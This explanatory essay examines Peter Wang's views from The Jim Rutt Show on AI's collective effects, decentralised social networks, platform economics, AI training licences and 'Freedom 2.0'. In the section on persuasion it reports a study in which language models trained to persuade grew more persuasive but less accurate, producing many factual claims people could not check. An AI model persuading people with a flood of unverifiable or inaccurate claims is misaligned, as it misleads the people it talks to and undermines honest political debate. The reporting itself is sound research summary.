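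Wang also wondered whether language contains intelligence that people acquire as they learn to speak. He compared it to Beethoven's sheet music, which is silent but lets any musician play what Beethoven composed. This is plausible as a claim about stored knowledge, since a child who learns the word "poison" benefits from other people's accidents. But it goes too far as an account of intelligence in general. In the same conversation, Rutt described wolves that had brought down an elk without language, coordinating better than human hunters.

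### What AI does to groups

In May 2026 Wang told Rutt that AI could transform people collectively "much more powerfully" than it could transform any one of them. He didn't say how, but an experiment on short stories suggests one way. In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write very short stories and offered some of them ideas from a language model. Readers thought the stories with AI ideas were better, but those stories were also more alike, so individual writers benefited while the group lost variety, much as in the coin game.

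Using different models may not restore the variety. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers compared time to a river or a weaver. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha had 118 people in India and the United States write about their own cultures. With AI suggestions, the Indians wrote more like the Americans, which fits Wang's concern about models trained mostly on English.

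None of these studies tested whether people who use similar models come to hold similar beliefs. Two models can both represent a story about a strike as close to one about wages, yet give different advice about whether to support the strikers, because companies also train models in how to answer. Even if beliefs became more alike, people who had each consulted a chatbot in private wouldn't know that they agreed, like the residents who got their flood warnings as private messages.

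In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had almost 77,000 people in Britain talk to 19 language models about 707 political issues and measured how their beliefs changed. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, while tailoring its arguments to the individual made less difference. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The result on tailoring counts somewhat against Wang's emphasis on narrowcasting, but the number of claims supports his worry about speed, since nobody can check that many during a conversation.

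Chatbots can shift voters' preferences modestly. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues studied 2,306 Americans before the 2024 election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. However, these people had agreed to take part in a study, and a campaign would first have to get voters to talk to its chatbot.

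People also use chatbots to find political facts. *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 13% of eligible British voters used one for information relevant to their vote in 2024. In trials with 2,858 people, chatbots improved political knowledge as much as searching the web did.

Journalists have been less impressed. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists in 18 countries grade about 3,000 answers to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of them, most often with the sources. Both results can be true, because an answer with a bad citation may still teach the reader something. (Companies have since replaced the models in both studies, so the error rates may be out of date.)

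All these people were using AI alone. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it with small groups in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*, a study of more than 5,000 people in Britain. Members wrote their opinions on a political question, a language model drafted a statement for the whole group, and the model revised it in response to their criticism. Participants preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and the groups ended up less divided.

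The statement also gave each group one text to consider together, which private chats do not provide. Brookings' *AI is changing the physics of collective intelligence* (2025) goes further, proposing AI "teammates" that record a meeting's arguments, feed them into computer models of, say, a country's energy system, and bring the results back to the meeting. It presents this as a hypothesis that needs testing. For now, the best support for Wang's claim that AI matters most collectively comes from experiments in which people use it together.

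### "Doomer, Foomer" and the quarrelling organs

In 2026 Wang complained to Rutt that the public debate about AI risk came down to whether people were for AI or against it, "Doomer, Foomer, or whatever". Doomers expect AI to destroy humanity, and "foom" is slang for an AI improving itself too quickly for anyone to keep up.

He had made a similar complaint on High Signal in February 2025, shortly after an AI summit in Paris. At the summit, he had held up his phone to show people about 80 lines of code, the core of a language model, and told them that this was not the bomb. He wanted people to talk less about spending $500 billion on chips or destroying data centres, and more about what cheap machine thinking could do for every schoolchild.

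The 80 lines of code are weak evidence of what the trained model can do, because by Wang's own account a model's knowledge comes from its data. He is also closer than he sounds to people who fear artificial general intelligence. In 2024 he told The Jim Rutt Show that the cybernetic systems people live among could escape their control, and that this was close to what those people worry about.

Wang's alternative is to stop treating AI as a weapon that one side must have and deny to the other. He compared rival powers such as America and China to a liver and a pancreas fighting to take over a body that needs both.

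But organs cooperate because they depend on the same body. A liver that destroyed the pancreas would endanger itself, and it can't move to another body. The body also restrains its own cells. Earlier in the same conversation, Wang described a white blood cell attacking a cancer cell that wants more than its share. A company may do very well when a rival collapses, and states have often outlived their enemies. Nothing like an immune system reliably restrains either. Wang himself thinks the trouble with Game A is that defectors can take their winnings elsewhere, which no organ can do.

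The analogy works better for dangers that would hit everyone, such as an AI that nobody could control. The United States and the Soviet Union shared the danger of nuclear war, and they still needed treaties, satellites and inspectors to check on each other. The Roman historian Livy writes that the senator Menenius Agrippa used the same comparison when the common people walked out of Rome in 494 BC. He told them how the limbs had once starved the belly and weakened themselves. They liked the story, but they came back only after the senate agreed to give them their own tribunes.

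## What would Wang build to help people reason together?

Wang wants communication tools that follow the trust people already have in one another, without a company in the middle of every conversation. He described most of this plan in 2019. In late 2024 he added a licence that would let authors state how AI developers may use their work. He also thinks tools won't be enough unless people come to see themselves differently.

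### Human networks and computer networks

In The Jim Rutt Show's *Anaconda CTO Peter Wang on The Distributed Internet*, Wang used Rutt's friend with the gun-control question as an example of a human network, which runs on trust, whereas a computer network only delivers messages. The internet's designers didn't think about trust because the early users mostly knew one another. Social media companies later added friends and followers, so their networks feel like human ones, but a stranger can reach Rutt's friend as easily as Rutt can. The software also has no good way to show which subjects Rutt is worth asking about.

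Rutt proposed groups of about 150 people, Dunbar's number. Some members would carry questions and answers between groups, as corresponding secretaries did among the American colonies before the Revolution. Groups would use weak links online to compare notes and strong face-to-face links to act.

Such a network could grow quickly. Suppose each group of 150 sends one member to a second-tier group of 150, and each of those groups sends one to a third tier, up to a fourth. (Rutt gave no structure or numbers, so these are illustrative.) The network would include about 506 million people, more than the US population, and a question could pass between any two of them in at most seven steps. But if each person relays the answer correctly 95% of the time, it survives seven steps intact only about 70% of the time. Groups could catch some errors by sending several correspondents and comparing what they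 bring back. Trust is harder to pass on, because Rutt's friend knows Rutt but has never met the person Rutt asked.

Rutt added the condition that the network must include enough people who think in the Enlightenment way. This matters a great deal because trust makes a message persuasive whether or not it is true. In 2018, rumours about child kidnappers spread through WhatsApp groups in India, often among people who knew one another, and led mobs to kill people. A network built on trust therefore still needs someone like Rutt who spends five minutes checking.

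Wang agreed with the plan "wholeheartedly" and thought it could reach a great many people, since email is still the largest and toughest social network. His only doubt was whether it could make as much money as venture capitalists want. The closest precedent he remembered was the web rings of the 1990s, in which, for example, fans of a television series linked their websites in a circle so visitors could go from one to the next.

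### A copy on every device

Wang traces much of what is wrong with social media to how engineers build it. Most apps keep everyone's data on the company's servers, so each new user adds costs that the company has to recover through fees or advertising. Wang wanted to remove the central server. He had worked out that nearly everything he read, watched or downloaded in a year, apart from high-resolution films, would fit on a chip the size of his little fingernail.

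Suppose the residents of a street keep a shared list of neighbours who will need help in a flood. Under Wang's design it would work like this:

1. Each resident has her own copy of the list, in a folder on her phone.
2. The app reads and changes only that copy, so it still works when the internet is down.
3. When two phones can reach each other, even without the internet, they exchange whatever has changed.
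4. The software merges the changes by fixed rules, so that all the phones end up with the same list.

The rules in the last step come from data structures called CRDTs (conflict-free replicated data types). If one resident adds number 12 while another adds number 30, both phones end up listing both houses, whichever change arrives first. If one deletes number 12 while another edits the note beside it, the programmers must have decided beforehand which change to keep. The method guarantees that the copies agree, but somebody still has to find out whether anyone at number 12 needs help.

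Wang backed two projects of this kind. Dat synchronised shared folders directly between people's computers. Beaker was a web browser that could open ordinary websites and also display Dat folders as websites. Visitors to a Dat site got a local copy, including its code, which they could change. Developers had used the two to make simple versions of Slack, Twitter and Facebook. Rutt asked whether any application had made the new platform compelling, as the spreadsheet VisiCalc had done for the Apple II, and Wang said it was still too early.

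Wang's connection with the social network Bluesky is less clear. His introduction on The Jim Rutt Show in January 2025 listed Bluesky among the projects he had been involved with, but neither Rutt nor Wang explained his role. Bluesky falls between Wang's design and an ordinary platform. Users can move their accounts and data to another host, but servers still carry the posts.

There are good reasons for that compromise. Rutt pointed out in 2019 that a distributed Facebook would be very hard to search if everyone kept their own copy, and Wang accepted that some central machinery would have to remain for speed and reliability. Deletion is also a problem, because nobody can make forty neighbours erase a photograph from their phones the way a company can remove it from its own servers.

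Wang was hopeful partly because a few programmers can do so much. He marvelled that a handful of part-time volunteers maintained software worth billions, and compared them to a medieval farmer who could feed all of Paris by cutting wheat for a few hours a week. One of his examples, OpenSSL, also shows the danger of relying on so few people. It protects traffic across much of the internet, but only four part-time workers maintained it, and he blamed understaffing for Heartbleed, a serious security flaw discovered in 2014. A network with no central company may also have nobody responsible for fixing it.

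### Block lists, downvotes and equal time

Wang also suggested changes to existing platforms. He told The Jim Rutt Show that every conversation has norms, but platforms give users almost no way to set them. Twitter could let people share their block lists. Someone who follows fifty people might then choose to hide any account that five of them have blocked, which would remove a troll from her feed before he targeted her. Wang also wanted a downvote or dislike button. Rutt wanted to rate each post separately for quality and importance, because a single "like" can't distinguish a well-argued post on a trivial subject from a clumsy one on an important subject.

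Wang's third idea was equal time. American broadcasters that give airtime to one election candidate must offer the same to rivals, and Wang pointed out that some people on Twitter had larger followings than the broadcast networks used to have. He didn't say who would get the right of reply, which is much harder to settle when thousands of people disagree with a post about vaccines than when two candidates are on a ballot.

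These proposals conflict, because equal time makes people hear from opponents while shared block lists make opponents easier to avoid. The lists hide trolls, but they also hide an honest critic whom five of a user's friends find tiresome. On X, a feature called Community Notes lets users write corrections to misleading posts, and X displays a correction only when people who have usually disagreed rate it helpful. Everyone who sees the post then sees the same note, which gives them a little of the joint attention that Wang thinks societies are losing. None of his proposals requires this kind of agreement between people who usually disagree, though the block lists would probably benefit from it.

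Wang expected shared block lists to change Twitter "instantly". The best comparison so far is the browser-extension experiment on X, which changed people's feelings about the other party only slightly. The researchers chose which posts to move, whereas Wang wants users to choose, but the result suggests that block lists would also have a modest effect.

### Who would pay?

Wang did not think platforms would adopt his changes, because they earn their money from advertising. Rutt proposed subscriptions instead. He argued that a company funded by a small monthly fee has no reason to keep people scrolling and would even prefer them to get what they came for and leave. He calculated that Facebook took in $1.99 a month per user and could probably make a profit on $1.25.

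Wang had once done the same sum and found out why it fails. Users' value to Facebook varies enormously around the average, and the people who can afford a subscription are the ones advertisers most want to reach. He guessed that such a person was worth $500 a year to Facebook. At $5 a month, they would pay $60 a year, and the company would lose $440.

Suppose a platform with 100 users earns $2,400 a year from advertising, or $24 per user, which is close to Rutt's average. Three wealthy users bring in $500 each, and the other 97 bring in $900 between them. If only the wealthy three switch from adverts to the $60 subscription, the platform's income falls by more than half, to $1,080.

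Rutt accepted that Facebook couldn't do this, but said a new company could because it has no advertising revenue to lose. If each user costs $15 a year to serve (Rutt's figure was $1.25 a month), a $60 annual fee leaves $45. The old platform also loses $500 for every wealthy user who moves. Wang thought a newcomer could also recruit through Facebook by giving people a button to invite their friends. But his deeper objection to the idea was that no central company should hold so much information about people, however it makes its money.

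Rutt is right about the newcomer's finances, but its potential customers, like the students on TikTok, may want to leave their current platform only if everyone else does. They would also have to pay for a subscription. An invitation button helps only if enough people accept at about the same time.

Subscriptions don't remove the incentive to capture attention either. In May 2026 Wang complained to Rutt about a Netflix executive who had called sleep the company's biggest competitor. Netflix's chief executive said this in 2017, when the service carried no advertising. People tend to cancel a service they hardly watch, so a company funded by subscriptions also has a reason to keep them watching instead of sleeping.

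In the same conversation Wang imagined a currency that would record such harm. Each sum would have two parts, like a complex number, so that a firm might earn $100 and also score minus five million for "human thriving". Profit couldn't cancel out the damage, because the two parts would be added up separately. But that separation would also let a firm ignore the second part. To make it matter, somebody would have to decide how many dollars a point of thriving is worth, and the scheme would then be much like a tax on harm, with the usual arguments over how to measure it.

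### AMPL and the trouble with owning ideas

In 2019 Wang wanted to abolish copyright, which he called a "radioactive albatross". He and Rutt had been discussing goods, such as songs, that one person can use without depriving another. Rutt wanted the people who make and maintain such goods to still receive some reward.

AI made that concern more pressing. On The Jim Rutt Show in January 2025, Wang described the Anaconda ML Public License (AMPL), a planned family of licences that would let authors specify how AI developers may use their work. He thought copyright was inadequate for this because it protects the expression of an idea but not the idea itself. He borrowed a comparison from the internet activist John Perry Barlow, who likened ideas to wine and books or recordings to bottles. The law protects the bottles, which was enough when people could get the wine only in bottles. Wang said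 a language model can extract the ideas from a work and leave the work itself intact.

For instance, a model trained on a restaurant critic's reviews might be able to write new ones in her style without repeating any of her sentences, and her newspaper may then decide that it doesn't need her. Wang was not entirely consistent about whether models copy. Earlier in the conversation, he had compared a model trained on an artist's pictures to a compressed archive with the prompt as its password, which implies that the model stores copies. Existing copyright law can deal with the passages that models sometimes reproduce word for word, and AMPL is for other uses of people's work in AI models.

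Under AMPL, an author might allow training if the finished model is free for teachers and researchers, and ask for payment once a commercial product passes some threshold. The terms would carry over to any model trained on the work, just as some open-source licences carry over to software built on the licensed code. Wang hoped businesses would welcome this, because they want models that won't get them sued.

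He and Rutt found several ways for it to fail:

- Developers have already trained on most of what is online, so strict terms on new work might protect established companies from newer rivals.
- A company can train its model in a country that allows it and carry the result home on a memory stick. Wang joked that its owner could say the numbers had come to him in a dream.
- Courts might rule that developers need no permission, in which case they could ignore the terms. Rutt thought that only new legislation would settle the matter, and he expected the lobbyists for existing rights-holders to shape it.

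Payment might also disappoint authors. Suppose AI companies put $100 million into a fund and pay it out by length for all the text in a training set of ten trillion tokens. An essay of 1,500 words, or about 2,000 tokens, would earn two cents. A fund could pay more for scarce or valuable work, but someone would have to judge which work qualifies.

Wang's two positions are closer than they look, because he still denies that anyone can own words. When Rutt praised the WELL, an early online community where nobody may quote a member without permission, Wang objected to its slogan, "You Own Your Own Words". He bases AMPL instead on an author's moral right to say what happens to her work. But open-source licences work because copyright lets programmers refuse permission to anyone who breaks the terms. Without copyright, AMPL would be unenforceable unless legislators created a new right over the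 use of ideas. Such a right could easily restrict more than copyright does, and Wang himself said it would be insane to let people claim a thought as their own.

A polite request can work in a small community. The WELL expels members who break its rule. Wang recalled that someone published a collection of a million Bluesky users' posts for AI research, then took it down after it made people furious. He wanted Bluesky to be the first platform to use AMPL, with a setting in each profile for how AI developers may use that person's posts. Shame works on a researcher who cares what Bluesky's users think of him, but it probably won't stop a company that secretly collects the same posts.

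Wang planned to hold drafting workshops in early 2025, but he doesn't seem to have published a text since. AI Commons' *AMPL* describes a licence with the same initials, the AI Model Public License, which is at public draft 0.9. *Silence is not a license. Permissions must be explicit*, also from AI Commons, traces that licence to work the group began in 2018. It's unclear whether the two projects are connected.

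They have a good deal in common. AI Commons offers a permissive basic licence with four optional additions. One makes developers release models trained on the material under the same terms, and another makes businesses above a certain revenue pay into a shared fund, much as Wang proposed. The other two cover credit for contributors and forbidden uses, such as some biometric surveillance. Authors can combine the additions as they like. AI Commons designed the basic licence to meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, but adding the forbidden uses would mean the licence no longer met it, because the definition does not allow limits on what people use software for.

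Lawyers are still reviewing the draft, and AI Commons presents its legal text as a demonstration and isn't asking others to adopt it. Its more practical contribution may be a registry where publishers declare their position on AI training in a form that software can read. AI Commons lists the registry as operational. Developers can look up publishers' wishes there but are free to ignore them, and Wang's version would have the same weakness.

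### Freedom 2.0 and the quiet telescope

Wang's cultural proposal is older than any of these. He described and read from "Freedom 2.0", his 2017 essay in Rally Point Journal, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Peter Wang on The Meaning Crisis and Consequentiality*, recorded in 2023. He argued that people in the West think of freedom as protection from one another, so that one person can gain liberty only if another loses it. He thought this idea made sense when kings could do as they pleased and there was never enough for everyone. Now that the world could feed and house everyone, he thought people needed a different idea of freedom, in which they become who they are through societies with shared values.

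He took part of this from the Indian teacher Jiddu Krishnamurti, who held that freedom begins with observing one's own mind and that having choices does not make a person free. Wang added that people should recognise themselves as a "substrate for empires of ideas". A man who shares an angry post may feel that he is expressing himself, but he is also spreading someone else's idea. Wang wanted a "process" that would give rise to new cultures and draw people in through delightful experiences, a little as Burning Man does. He said the internet had made this possible because people can now find their tribe wherever they live, though he acknowledged that it had also helped conspiracy theorists find theirs.

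A test of Freedom 2.0 would therefore need to distinguish good tribes from bad ones. Asking members whether they feel free or fulfilled won't do that, since members of a cult may say yes. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to communities run the way Wang proposes or to ordinary clubs that meet as often. A year later, everyone could play the coin game, first with fellow members and then with strangers. If Wang's communities make people generous only to one another, they have produced loyalty, which is much easier to create than the wider cooperation he wants. The researchers could also show each group evidence against something most of its members believe, and see who changes their mind and how the others treat them.

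By 2026 he was putting more weight on each person's inner work. He told Rutt that "developing better calibration internally" lets people see further, and compared this to the James Webb Space Telescope, which can detect faint light because engineers put it above the atmosphere and keep its instruments extremely cold. For example, someone who has learned through meditation to notice her own agitation can ask why a piece of news upset her before she acts on it. Wang thinks this inner work will help people create better societies.

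The telescope's engineers can check it against stars whose brightness they already know. People can similarly check their forecasts against what happens. If a well-calibrated person gives many events a 60% chance, about 60% of them happen. Researchers often score a forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who is right six times in ten averages 0.24 if she says she is 60% sure each time, but 0.33 if she says 90%.

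Researchers could assign groups of ten people to eight weeks of meditation, choir singing for the same number of hours, or practice at estimating probabilities. Everyone would then forecast the same events, first alone and then with their group. If Wang is right, the meditators should forecast more accurately than the singers, and their lead should be larger when they forecast together. Outperforming the groups that practised estimating would be harder, because meditation might make people calmer without making them more accurate, and feedback on their estimates might improve their judgement more.
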